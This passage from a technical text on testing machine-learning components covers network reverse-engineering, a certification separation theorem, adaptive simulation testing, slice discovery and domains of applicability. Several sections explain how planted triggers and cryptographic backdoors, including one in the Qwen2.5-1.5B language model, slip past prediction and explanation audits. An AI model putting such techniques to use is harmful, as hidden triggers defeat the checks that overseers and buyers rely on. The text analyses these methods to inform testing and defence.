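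Their method relies on a ReLU network being linear except where a neuron switches on or off, which puts a kink in the output. In the small network, when x₂ is held at 0.5 and x₁ rises from 0 to 1, the output climbs from 0.5 to 1 and then stays flat, with the kink at x₁ = 0.5. When x₂ is 0.3, the kink is at x₁ = 0.3. Both points lie on the line x₁ − x₂ = 0, which gives the neuron's weights as 1 and −1, up to a common factor.

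For a larger network, the algorithm looks for kinks along many lines through the input space and fits a flat surface around each one. If the surface is still flat far from that kink, it belongs to a first-layer neuron, and its equation gives that neuron's weights. The surfaces of deeper neurons bend where they cross the surfaces of earlier neurons, and the amount of bending gives the weight connecting the two neurons.

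In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. To their knowledge, nobody had previously recovered even the first layer of a fully connected network with two hidden layers. Their method is still far from practical for identifying a modern component. *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) lists scalability and complex architectures among the method's limitations.

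The method also requires complete freedom to choose the inputs. Rolnick and Körding contrast this with learning a network from inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, a problem that earlier work had shown to be hard in general. They search far from the origin, where the kinks are less crowded. For an image network, inputs that far out would probably look nothing like photographs.

Restricting the inputs can hide part of a network. Inside the box, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first ReLU of the small network always returns its input unchanged. If an engineer removed it, leaving y = (x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), no query inside the box would reveal the difference. Outside the box, at x₁ = x₂ = −1, the original network gives 0 and the altered one gives −2.

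### The separation theorem

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, a preprint from August 2026, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis base a theorem on a similar gap. They argue that no check on a model's predictions can establish that the model is trustworthy.

Let X be an input, Y its true label and f(X) the model's output. A prediction-side certificate is any quantity that depends only on the joint distribution of these three in the data used for certification. Examples include accuracy, calibration (how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and conformal coverage (how often a set of candidate labels contains the true one).

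Shakhovska and colleagues define a certificate based on how the model computes its answers. For each input variable, they average the size of the slope of the model's score over a set of reference inputs. These averages form a sensitivity profile. F is the cosine similarity between this profile and a reference profile, so it equals 1 when the two point in the same direction.

The theorem states that, for any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and ½, there exist two models f and f′, a certification distribution P and a deployment distribution P′ such that:

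- every prediction-side certificate has the same value for both models on P;
- F(f) = 1 and F(f′) ≤ 1 − β;
- on P′, the accuracy of f′ is at least γ lower than that of f.

The proof adds an input v that is always 0 in the certification data. Model f ignores v, while f′ gives it a weight W, so their scores are related by

s′(x) = s(x) + W·v

On the certification data, W·v is 0, so the two models give identical outputs and any quantity calculated from those outputs is the same for both. Their sensitivity profiles differ because the slope with respect to v is W in f′ and 0 in the other model. For a linear model whose original profile has length a, F(f′) is a/√(a² + W²), which approaches 0 as W grows. If P′ includes cases with v = 1, their scores rise by W in f′, and a large enough W makes many of its predictions wrong.

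Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction on an artificial classification problem with W = 8. Both models had an accuracy of 0.824, a coverage of 0.882 and a calibration error of 0.020. F was 1 for the first model and 0.19 for the second. Once v became active, the first model's accuracy stayed at 0.824, while the second's fell to 0.409.

The input v need not be exactly 0 during certification. In a further test where v varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, the two models' coverage differed by less than 0.005, while the gap in F stayed near 0.4. A sensor channel that rarely registers anything in normal operation could behave like this, as could a trigger that an attacker has planted.

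F, which Shakhovska and colleagues call "fidelity", measures how closely a model's profile matches that of a reference model, not how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. The slopes of f′ describe f′ accurately, but its F is low because its profile differs from that of the reference, f. If f′ had been the reference, its F would have been 1. An auditor therefore needs a trusted model to use as the reference.

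### The competence envelope and its tests on text

Shakhovska and colleagues use the two types of certificate to define a competence envelope,

C(f, E) = { ω : R(ω) ≥ r₀ and F(ω) ≥ f₀ }

where E is the method that explains the model's outputs, R is predictive reliability, and r₀ and f₀ are the lowest acceptable values. An operating point ω has four coordinates: drift in the data, scarcity of data, contamination by an adversary and degraded computing resources. This is stricter than a performance envelope because the explanation must pass as well as the prediction.

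Shakhovska and colleagues used 30,066 messages from 11 Telegram channels that report on war in their main experiment. They trained a linear classifier to predict from a message's text whether readers would forward it heavily. They used between 300 and 4,000 training examples from January 2026 and tested the classifier on each month up to May. They required coverage of at least 0.88 and S, which is 1 − F, of no more than 0.20.

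With 2,400 training examples, coverage fell from 0.93 in January to 0.82 in May. S rose from 0.13 with 4,000 examples to 0.33 with 300. Only 4 of the 25 combinations of month and training size met both requirements, all in January or February with at least 2,400 examples. The same pattern appeared in 36,642 Reddit posts about climate. Coverage on the Telegram data also declined over time for four other types of classifier.

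Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that the two certificates detect different problems, because coverage responds to drift and S to scarcity. But this independence is partly built in. In their tables, S is the same in every month for a given training size, because they calculate it from the trained model and the month affects only the test data. Changing the training size also produces a different model, so the scarcity axis describes a training procedure rather than the limits of one finished component.

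Coverage is also a weak standard of performance, because when there are only two possible labels, a prediction set that contains both is always correct. In February, the classifier with 2,400 training examples was right about only 75% of the messages inside the competence envelope.

In a second experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues simulated an attack by adding a rare cue to some of the heavily forwarded training messages, so that the classifier learned to associate the cue with forwarding. They then added the cue to messages that readers had seldom forwarded. They measured attack success as the share of these messages that the classifier labelled as heavily forwarded.

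| Share of training messages with the cue | Attack success | Coverage | Validation accuracy | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 0.90 | 73% | 0.10 |
| 15% | 66% | 0.89 | 75% | 0.11 |
| 35% | 77% | 0.90 | 79% | 0.12 |
| 60% | 84% | 0.89 | 82% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 88% | 0.90 | 89% | 0.18 |

The prediction-side measures were useless here, and accuracy even improved, because the validation messages also contained the cue. In a separate run with clean certification data, coverage again barely moved. S rose along with attack success, which Shakhovska and colleagues take as evidence for their approach. But S never reached their limit of 0.20, so all of these models would have passed the explanation certificate. At 15%, the attack already worked two times out of three, and S had hardly changed.

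They also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, after adapting it to the Telegram task. Its coverage fell from 0.886 to 0.811 over five months, much like that of the simpler classifiers. They then planted a trigger phrase in 20% of the training messages in one class. Attack success was 99%, compared with 39% without planting, while coverage on clean data stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. The explanation audit also missed the trigger because it examined only clean messages, and a phrase that is absent from a message cannot be credited for the model's output.

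Shakhovska and colleagues report this as a limit of their framework. The limit is important because Qwen was the only large language model in the study, and neither certificate detected the attack on it. The poisoning test used one run per setting, but the gap between 39% and 99% is too large to blame on noise.

The study's early-warning results are more tentative. A monitor that needs no labels tracked the rise in error over time, with a rank correlation of 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit. Each correlation was calculated from only five periods, and with so few, a correlation of 0.60 or more would occur by chance about one time in six. The paper also claims that the monitor anticipates errors up to six years ahead, although the Reddit test ran only from 2019 to 2023.

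### What a chosen query would reveal

A tester who can choose the inputs can easily defeat the theorem's construction by setting v to 1 in any certification case and comparing the answers. Model f gives the same answer as before, but in the numerical example f′ labelled cases as positive in 98% of attacks, so a few queries would almost certainly expose f′. With only about a dozen inputs, the tester could change each one in turn.

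Estimating the sensitivity profile doesn't require access to the weights. A slope is the change in output divided by a small change in input, so two queries are enough to estimate it. The profile distinguishes the models because it depends on how their outputs change when v moves away from 0, and ordinary outputs at such inputs would distinguish them too. The theorem is therefore mainly a limit on passive sampling, the same problem as with the system recorded only at rest.

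Shakhovska and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that when a supplier keeps a model's weights and gradients secret, nobody can certify it against this kind of failure before deployment "under the theorem's information constraints". Those constraints let the certifier see only outputs for data drawn from P, a limit that doesn't apply to a customer who can send the model any input.

They also mistakenly classify robustness proofs as prediction-side guarantees. Suppose a verifier examines a box around a test case, and v can vary by 0.1 within the box. With W = 8, this variation can change the score of f′ by 0.8, but the score of f doesn't depend on v. The verifier can therefore distinguish two models that agree on all the certification data.

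Access to the slopes does not guarantee detection either. Suppose the planted term were W·ReLU(v − 0.5) instead of W·v. Its slope would be 0 wherever v was below 0.5, so auditing slopes on clean data would not reveal the term, yet setting v to 1 would still raise the score by W/2. Detection depends mostly on whether the test includes inputs that activate the hidden behaviour.

Inputs that trigger hidden behaviour can be hard to find when the tester doesn't know what to vary. A trigger phrase of three words from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10¹⁵ possibilities. Testers can do better than trying every phrase, but Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can defeat any efficient search. Roughly, the attacker makes the hidden behaviour depend on a digital signature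 inside the input. Anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger it, which is believed to be infeasible. For some restricted kinds of training, Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that even someone who can read all the weights cannot feasibly distinguish the altered model from a clean one.

This is a deeper limit on testing than the separation theorem, but it rests on stronger assumptions. The separation theorem holds even for a tester with unlimited computing power, but a single well-chosen query is enough to get around it. Goldwasser and colleagues let the tester choose every query and limit only the computing time. Their result also means that access to a model's internals, the remedy Shakhovska and colleagues propose, may not be enough. A verifier that checks every case could in principle find the trigger, but doing so would amount to forging the signature.

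Neither result implies that ordinary training produces failures this hard to detect. An attacker has to design the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues deliberately, whereas testing a classifier on a green school bus will show whether it has come to rely on the colour green. Varying the inputs is therefore a sensible way to look for accidental faults, but a buyer who suspects sabotage also needs assurance about who trained the component and how.

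## Simulation experiments that search for the boundary of failure

Verifiers can rarely handle a large network that makes a series of decisions in a changing environment, so engineers usually test such a component in simulation. A simulator can simulate fog, faulty sensors and near collisions without endangering anyone, but every run takes time. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) cites an industrial satellite model that takes about 84 minutes on average to simulate 24 hours of operation. At that speed, testing every combination of ten values for each of five conditions would take 100,000 runs, or about 16 years on one computer.

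Most of those runs would add little information about the boundary because they would fall well inside or well outside the envelope. Suppose a component has two operating conditions, each scaled from 0 to 1, and a straight line across the resulting square marks the edge of its envelope. Only about 2% of randomly chosen runs would fall within 0.01 of that line. A grid also fixes every run in advance, as the flight controller's Latin hypercube samples did. Adaptive methods instead use the results so far to choose the next run.

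### Level-set estimation

Level-set estimation means finding all the points where an unknown function exceeds a threshold. If the function is a component's success rate and the threshold is the required rate, those points make up the performance envelope. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues developed the standard algorithm in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (2013) to find where algae in a lake exceeded a safe level. They used a boat, and every measurement took time and battery power.

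The algorithm first fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(c, c′) sets how closely the values at conditions c and c′ are related, and nearby conditions are normally related more closely. Let y be the list of results so far, K the matrix of kernel values between the tested conditions, k(c) the list of kernel values between c and each of them, s² the variance of the measurement noise and I the identity matrix. The estimate and its uncertainty at c are

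μ(c) = k(c)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y
σ²(c) = k(c, c) − k(c)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(c)

The algorithm then compares the interval μ ± βσ with the threshold h. (Gotovos and colleagues write the multiplier as √β.) It classifies a condition as inside the envelope if the whole interval lies above h, classifies it as outside if the whole interval lies below h, and otherwise leaves it unclassified. For each unclassified condition, it then measures how far the interval extends above h and how far below, and keeps the smaller distance. The next run goes to the condition for which this distance is largest. The table shows one round with h = 0.9 and β = 2.

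| Condition | μ | σ | Interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.93 to 1.01 | Inside |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.80 | Outside |
| C | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.78 to 0.98 | Sample next |

B has the largest uncertainty, but another run there would be wasted because even its upper limit is below 0.9. (A's upper limit exceeds 1 because a plain Gaussian process does not know that a success rate can't.)

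Suppose the engineer runs about 120 simulations at C and 95% of them succeed, which gives a standard error of about 0.02. Combining this result with the earlier estimate moves μ to 0.94 and σ to 0.019. The new interval runs from 0.903 to 0.977, so C is inside the envelope. The result also narrows the intervals at neighbouring conditions, and may show whether some of them are inside the envelope without simulating them.

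Gotovos and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the algorithm classifies every point correctly to within a chosen margin. The proof assumes that the true function is a typical draw from the Gaussian process, with a known kernel. This assumption may not hold for a trained network. If the kernel is chosen for success that changes gradually, σ can be small between two successful tests even when a narrow region of failure lies between them.

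In tests on measurements from Lake Zurich and on the response times of 1,568 internet servers, the algorithm clearly outperformed a rule that always samples where σ is largest. It did about as well as the straddle heuristic, an older rule that chooses points in nearly the same way but came without a proof. Because σ depends on where the samples are and not on their results, the algorithm can also choose a batch of 30 points at once with little loss of accuracy. This is useful in simulation, where runs can go in parallel.

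An engineer may care more about certifying as large a region as possible than about finding the exact boundary. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) therefore choose the run that should most enlarge the region classified as above the threshold. *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) applies boundary search to autonomous systems. After the search finds the performance boundaries, a clustering step groups the test scenarios by the type of performance they produce and ranks them by how well they reveal a change in the system's behaviour. The ranking helps an engineer choose tests to repeat after a software update.

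### Tracing the boundary and finding pairs across it

When only two conditions vary, an algorithm can follow the boundary without a statistical model. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that starts from one success and one failure. It tests the midpoint and keeps halving the gap until a success and a failure are less than a chosen distance r apart. The boundary must pass between them, so both points are within r of it.

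EDGE then draws a circle of radius r around each of the two points and tests one of the places where the circles cross. The new point replaces whichever of the two had the same outcome. EDGE repeats this step, always moving in the same direction, until it returns to its starting point.

Goutham and colleagues compared EDGE with a grid and with an active-learning method based on support vector machines, which fit a boundary between two classes of points. The table gives their results for the Rosenbrock function, a standard mathematical test case. The boundary error is the average gap between the estimated and true boundaries.

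| Distance r | Method | Runs | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | EDGE | 973 | 0.103 |
| 0.1 | Grid | 14,641 | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | Active learning | 973 | 0.845 |
| 0.05 | EDGE | 1,948 | 0.052 |
| 0.05 | Grid | 58,081 | 0.051 |
| 0.05 | Active learning | 1,948 | 0.600 |

Halving r doubles the number of runs for EDGE, which follows a line, but quadruples it for a grid, which fills an area. EDGE's advantage over active learning is less certain, because Goutham and colleagues left the active-learning kernel at its default settings and didn't compare EDGE with level-set estimation.

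EDGE also has serious limitations for testing components. It works with only two conditions, and the study used mathematical functions and a small model of a power grid. If a separate region of failure lay inside the envelope, EDGE could trace the outer boundary and miss that region. When outcomes are random, one unlucky run can put a point on the wrong side of the boundary.

A neighbouring success and failure are useful even without the rest of the boundary, since an engineer can compare them to see what changed. Software testers have long looked for such pairs by hand. Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022), in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, automate the search by scoring each pair of inputs a and b with

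(distance between outputs) / (distance between a and b)

One example is a program that converts a number of bytes into readable text. It turns 9,949,999 into "9.9 MB" and 9,950,001 into "10.0 MB". If the output distance is the difference in text length, this pair scores 1/2, while 2,099 and 2,101 score 0 because both give "2.1 kB". The method doesn't need a specification of correct behaviour, but without one it can't show whether a jump is a fault. The jump in this example comes from ordinary rounding.

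DeepJanus, a tool by Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella (2020), searches for pairs of similar inputs where a component succeeds on one and fails on the other. For a lane-keeping network, a pair is two nearly identical roads, and the simulated car stays in its lane on only one of them. When the network was well trained, almost all the roads it found were unrealistic and broke the rules of civil engineering. A poorly trained network also failed on many valid roads. The pairs show whether the boundary of failure lies within the conditions the component is meant to handle.

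### The likeliest path to a failure

Controllers and collision-avoidance systems fail through a sequence of events, so the search has to cover whole sequences. Almost any system will fail if the sequence is severe enough, such as when an oncoming car swerves at the last moment and leaves no time to react. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for the most likely failures of prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Their search controls the random events in the simulator, such as a pilot's decision to turn. Each simulated path is scored by adding the logarithms of its events' probability densities. If the aircraft avoid each other, a penalty that depends on how far apart they stay is subtracted. Adding logarithms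 is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the paths that end in failure, the most likely one scores highest. Monte Carlo tree search, a reinforcement-learning method, uses the scores of earlier paths to decide which events to try next, and it needs no access to the system's internals.

Lee and colleagues defined failure as two aircraft passing within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The search found a near collision from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. In one encounter, the system issued a climb instruction, but the pilot's aircraft had dropped below the other one before the pilot reacted. In several encounters with three aircraft, all of them received instructions to climb at the same rate, which left them no farther apart in height.

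The search steers each encounter towards a collision, so the 18% is not a failure rate. It also doesn't show that the search is efficient. With 2,000 iterations per search, the two-aircraft study used about 200,000 simulated encounters. A later version of the system had 1.7 near collisions per 10,000 random encounters from the same traffic model, so random sampling might have found about 35 in that many runs. This comparison is rough, because the systems differed and Lee and colleagues wanted the most likely failure from each starting point, which random sampling does not provide.

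They also extended the method to compare two systems by searching for sequences in which the new system fails but the old one does not. The survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) lists later applications to flight management, self-driving cars and large language models. It also notes that stress tests do not guarantee performance, because they may miss scenarios in which the system fails.

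### Three goals that need different samplers

A search for one failure should return to conditions where the component has failed before. Mapping the boundary requires runs on both sides of it, and enough runs elsewhere to find separate failure regions. Estimating the probability of failure also requires accounting for how often each condition occurs in use.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combines samplers for all of these goals. Each round includes one run where the Gaussian process is uncertain, one near the predicted boundary and one inside the predicted failure region. All three samplers favour conditions that are likely to occur in use, though the first two do so less as the search goes on. Moss and colleagues tested the samplers separately and together on an artificial problem with two square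 failure regions, using 90 runs each time and averaging over five repeats.

| Sampler | Runs that failed | Error in failure probability | Map agrees with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain conditions | 4% | 4% | 98.0% |
| Predicted boundary | 41% | 94% | 96.0% |
| Predicted failures | 71% | 22% | 96.0% |
| Uncertain conditions and boundary | 19% | 18% | 98.0% |
| All three | 30% | 4% | 97.8% |

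Sampling inside predicted failure regions found the most failures but estimated their probability poorly. The boundary sampler did not produce a good map by itself. It tended to refine the edge of one square without finding the other. Failures occupy about 5% of the area, so a blank map that showed no failures would agree with the truth about 95% of the time. Combining all three methods gave the best estimate of failure probability, but it was only slightly better than sampling uncertain conditions alone (3.6% error against 4.4%), and five repeats are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that difference.

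Moss and colleagues then tested a runway-detection neural network built by Xwing, an aviation company that also funded the study. A flight simulator generated images for approach angles from 1° to 7° and distances from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs, but the estimated probability of a miss in use was 0.58%. At that rate, random sampling of likely approaches would have produced about six misses in 999 runs.

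The two percentages differ because the search deliberately returned to difficult approaches. To correct for this, Moss and colleagues applied the fitted Gaussian process to a grid of 250,000 conditions and calculated

estimated failure probability = Σ p(cᵢ) g(cᵢ) / Σ p(cᵢ)

where p(cᵢ) is the likelihood of condition cᵢ in use and g(cᵢ) is 1 if the model predicts failure there and 0 otherwise. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. That doesn't show it was right, because nobody knows the detector's true failure probability. On three artificial problems with known answers, 999 runs gave errors below 1%, compared with 10% to 45% for Latin hypercube samples of the same size.

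O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues likewise use adaptive sampling to estimate how often an entire self-driving system would crash. They argue that validating such a system on real roads would take billions of miles because accidents are rare.

### Letting a cheaper model stand in for the simulator

The Gaussian process in these methods is a surrogate model of the test results. In a review of 14 studies, Nejati and colleagues found that eight used surrogates to score candidate tests without running the simulator. Three used them to generate new tests in promising regions, and three used them to choose which tests to keep.

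A surrogate may reject a test that would have exposed a failure. One safeguard is to fit several surrogates and run the full simulator whenever their predictions disagree. This works only if the surrogates make different mistakes. If they were all fitted to the same records, and those records included no fog, they could agree and still be wrong about fog.

The number of conditions also limits adaptive search. The runway study used two, and *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (2018) covers problems with one to six. The computing time of an exact Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of results. Adding weather, time of day, camera angle and the choice of airport to the runway test would therefore make the problem considerably harder, even with adaptive search.

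### A set of states that the system never leaves

Failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If it is 20 m from a wall, no controller can prevent a crash, but a map that records only collisions would show that position as safe.

*A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines the safe operable domain as a set of states that contains no failures and that the system never leaves once inside. Control theorists call such a set robustly forward invariant. The states in which the car, moving at speed v, is at least v²/16 from the wall form such a set, provided its controller always brakes in time to keep it there.

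Their algorithm divides the states into small boxes and begins with every box that isn't already a failure. It starts a run from a randomly chosen box. If the run ends in a collision, the algorithm removes that box and any others from which earlier runs led to it. If the run reaches a state outside the current set without a collision, the algorithm adds that state. It stops after enough consecutive runs have left the set unchanged. To conclude with confidence 1 − α that at most a share q of the starting boxes lead out of the set, it needs

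N ≥ ln α / ln(1 − q)

runs. For 90% confidence and q = 0.1%, N is 2,302. The calculation is the same as for the flight controller's flawless descents.

Weng and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated robots avoiding collisions with each other. Six numbers described the robots' relative position and velocities. The measured safe set was smaller than the one predicted by control theory. One reason is that the theory assumes continuous control, while the robots update their commands only every 0.1 s, so they need more room when approaching each other than the theory predicts.

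The algorithm took 5,250 runs on average, and the size of its safe set implied a collision rate of 1.08%. Random sampling with 50,000 runs gave 1.09%. The close agreement is partly luck, because random sampling error alone would shift the second figure by about 0.05 percentage points. The reduction in runs may be smaller in problems with more state variables, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables.

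### When the simulator is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that they map failures in the simulator, which may differ from failures in the world. Adaptive search can make the problem worse. If a simulator renders wet tarmac badly and the detector fails on those images, the search will use many runs exploring a failure that wouldn't occur on a real runway. A simulator that doesn't reproduce a real weakness is more dangerous, because the search will direct runs away from the conditions that cause it.

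Extra runs do not correct either error. If a detector's success rate near the edge of its envelope falls by one percentage point for every 10 m of lost visibility, and the simulator overstates success by three points, the estimated boundary will be set at a visibility 30 m too low. More runs shrink σ and make the boundary look more certain without reducing this 30 m error.

Lee and colleagues identify such simplifications in their own study. Their simulated sensors had no noise, and pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay. The simulator also omitted the effect of early traffic alerts, which make pilots less likely to manoeuvre suddenly towards another aircraft. Some of the failures they found are therefore even rarer in reality than the model predicts. However, the developers of ACAS X recognised the conflicting instructions to three aircraft as a known problem, so at least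 one finding reflected the system's actual logic.

Physical tests can measure how often failures found in simulation also happen in the real world. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Daniel Fremont and colleagues selected scenarios in simulation and repeated them on a test track with a real self-driving car. About 60% of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than 90% of the safe ones were also safe there. Both percentages are imprecise because there were few track runs. Andrea Stocco and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Mind the Gap!* (2022), using a small physical car and a simulated version of it. Many results transferred, but some discrepancies were serious enough to cast doubt on conclusions drawn from simulation alone.

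These results support using simulation to decide what to test physically. Engineers can check the failures it predicts, so those predictions are useful even if four in ten are false alarms. Relying on a simulated success calls for more caution, because a failure rate of a few per cent among supposedly safe scenarios would be unacceptable for many vehicles.

Moss and colleagues propose checking their runway map by flying a representative set of safe approaches and comparing the detector's real outputs with its simulated ones. A human pilot could fly the aircraft while the detector ran, so nobody would be endangered if it failed to detect the runway. The check would still leave out the steepest approaches, which are too dangerous to fly. It would also need many flights, because even if all of 30 test flights agreed with the simulator, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as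 9.5% at 95% confidence.

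## Test data and usage data: subgroups, domains of applicability and failure rates

Many components lack a simulator good enough to search for failures, but their developers have a test set with correct answers and perhaps a log of the inputs the component received in service. These data come from the world and so avoid a simulator's errors, but engineers can't use them to test conditions they don't include. Engineers can still learn a good deal from them about where a component fails and how often it will fail in use.

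### Finding the groups that an average hides

If every record includes the visibility, an engineer can calculate a success rate for each visibility band, as in the runway-light example. Images often lack such labels. For example, neural networks that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays have learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a network tends to miss patients without a drain, many of whom have not yet been diagnosed. If the hospital's data don't record who had a drain, nobody can calculate separate error rates for patients with and without one.

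Slice discovery is the search for such groups without labels, where a slice is a set of examples that share some attribute. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps:

- A pretrained network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar images lie close together. The same network can place phrases in the same space.
- A mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points, sorts the images into clusters. It uses the correct labels and the component's predictions as well as the embeddings, so a cluster tends to hold images that look alike and on which the component makes the same kind of error.
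- Domino matches each cluster to text in the shared space and outputs a description of it.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on weak slices they already knew. They built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, they hid a label from Domino and used a model that did worse on the examples with that label. Some slices were rare in the training data, some broke a correlation the model had learned, and others contained many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of settings.

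Domino missed nearly two slices in three, so an engineer who runs it and finds nothing has learned little. The scoring was also lenient in that it considered only the ten examples a method ranked highest, so a method could score well without finding the extent of the weak region.

A search through many groups will also find some with high failure rates that are due only to chance. Suppose a detector fails on 2.1% of images regardless of their content, and a program checks 1,000 separate groups of 50 images. About 20 of the groups will contain four or more failures, a failure rate of at least 8%. An engineer should therefore measure a suspicious group's failure rate again on images that were not used in the search.

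People also have to interpret the clusters. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Nari Johnson and colleagues showed 15 participants 40 slices from two slice-discovery algorithms and asked them where an object detector did badly. The algorithms gave some benefit over a naive baseline, but participants had difficulty turning a set of pictures into a hypothesis. The study is too small to determine the size of the benefit, but it does show that a coherent cluster doesn't guarantee that people will draw a correct conclusion about the component.

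### Combinations that the data never contain

Slice discovery finds only weaknesses that appear in the records. Combinatorial coverage, a measure from software testing, shows which combinations of conditions are missing from the records. The tester lists the possible values of each condition and chooses a number t. Coverage is the share of all possible combinations of t values, each from a different condition, that occur at least once in the records.

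Suppose each runway-light record includes the visibility (three bands), the time of day (day or night) and the runway surface (dry or wet). There are 16 possible pairs of values: 6 of visibility and time, 6 of visibility and surface, and 4 of time and surface. If the data contain no night approaches in visibility below 500 m and no wet runways at night, pair coverage is 14/16, or 87.5%. These two gaps rule out 4 of the 12 three-way combinations, so three-way coverage is at most 67%.

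Pairs are popular because their number stays manageable. Ten conditions with five values each have about 9.8 million full combinations but only 1,125 pairs, and a single image covers 45 of those pairs. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (2021), Erin Lanus and colleagues compare data sets by calculating the share of combinations in one set that are missing from another. Engineers can use this measure to see when a component is about to meet combinations of conditions that were absent from its training data.

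The measure would have shown that the foggy approaches all came from one airport, because the pairs combining fog with every other airport would have been missing. But a single image is enough to cover a pair, however badly the component performs on it, and the measure leaves out any condition that nobody listed. High coverage means only that the data could reveal a weakness involving the covered pairs.

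### Rules that mark off a reliable region

Materials scientists call the region in which they can trust a model its domain of applicability. *Artificial intelligence-guided design of high-entropy materials from bulk to nanoscale* defines it as the region of feature space where the training data adequately support the predictions. (A feature is one of the numbers that describe an input.) For alloys, according to the paper, the region may need to cover processing and grain size as well as composition. Other researchers draw the boundary from measured errors instead, so their domain is an estimate of the performance envelope.

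The boundary is valuable in materials science because scientists use models to screen candidate compounds and can choose the candidates. A model that is poor on average may be very useful for one group of materials. Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, looked for such groups for three models that predict the formation energy, a measure of stability, of oxides containing aluminium, gallium and indium. The models used the same learning method but described the crystals in different ways (MBTR, SOAP and n-gram), and their average errors were almost identical.

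Sutton and colleagues described each domain by a rule that joins simple limits with "and". For MBTR, the rule admits crystals with at least 50 atoms in the repeating unit, an angle of at most 98.83° between its two longest sides, and an average distance of at most 2.06 Å between aluminium and oxygen atoms. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) A search algorithm chose the rule with the highest value of

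impact = (share of materials that satisfy the rule) × (average error overall − average error under the rule)

A rule that covers half the materials and lowers the error by 4 units scores the same as one that covers a quarter and lowers it by 8. Each search used 500 test materials, and another 100 provided an independent check.

The table gives errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per metal atom. Sutton and colleagues do not state the errors outside the domains, so those figures are approximations calculated from the other averages. An error is large if it exceeds 24.9, which is half the typical energy gap between the most stable crystal structure and the next most stable.

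| Model | Materials inside | Error overall | Error inside | Error outside | Large errors overall | Large errors inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBTR | 44% | 14.2 | 7.6 | 19 | 12.8% | 1.7% |
| SOAP | 78% | 14.1 | 11.7 | 23 | 13.3% | 9.0% |
| n-gram | 52% | 14.7 | 10.2 | 20 | 16.2% | 10.8% |

If ε is 24.9 units and τ is 95%, the MBTR domain as a whole meets the standard, with a success rate of 98.3%, while the other two domains do not. The 1.7% failure rate seems to come from only about three of 176 materials, but the true rate of large errors is probably still below 5%. A fourth model, which used only averaged properties of the atoms, had an error of 65.5 units overall and 60.2 inside its best domain, so the search does not find a reliable region for every model.

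The rules also helped to explain the models. The SOAP rule excluded crystals whose repeating unit was more than 3.87 times as long as it was wide. SOAP describes the surroundings of each atom only out to a fixed radius, which Sutton and colleagues set to 10 Å, but some units were about 24 Å long. When they raised the radius to 30 Å, the limit disappeared from the rule, which confirmed that the shorter radius had caused it.

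Without such a check, the limits in a rule are weak evidence about causes. Foppa and Scheffler (2025), in *Coherent collections of rules describing exceptional materials*, point out that many subgroups usually have similar scores, so the top-scoring rule isn't the only good one. But Sutton and colleagues found the same rule in at least four of six searches for each of the three models, which suggests these rules were fairly stable.

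### Convex hulls and densities

A rule of this kind defines a region with flat sides parallel to the axes. A convex hull, the smallest region that contains a set of points and all their weighted averages, is more flexible. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points.

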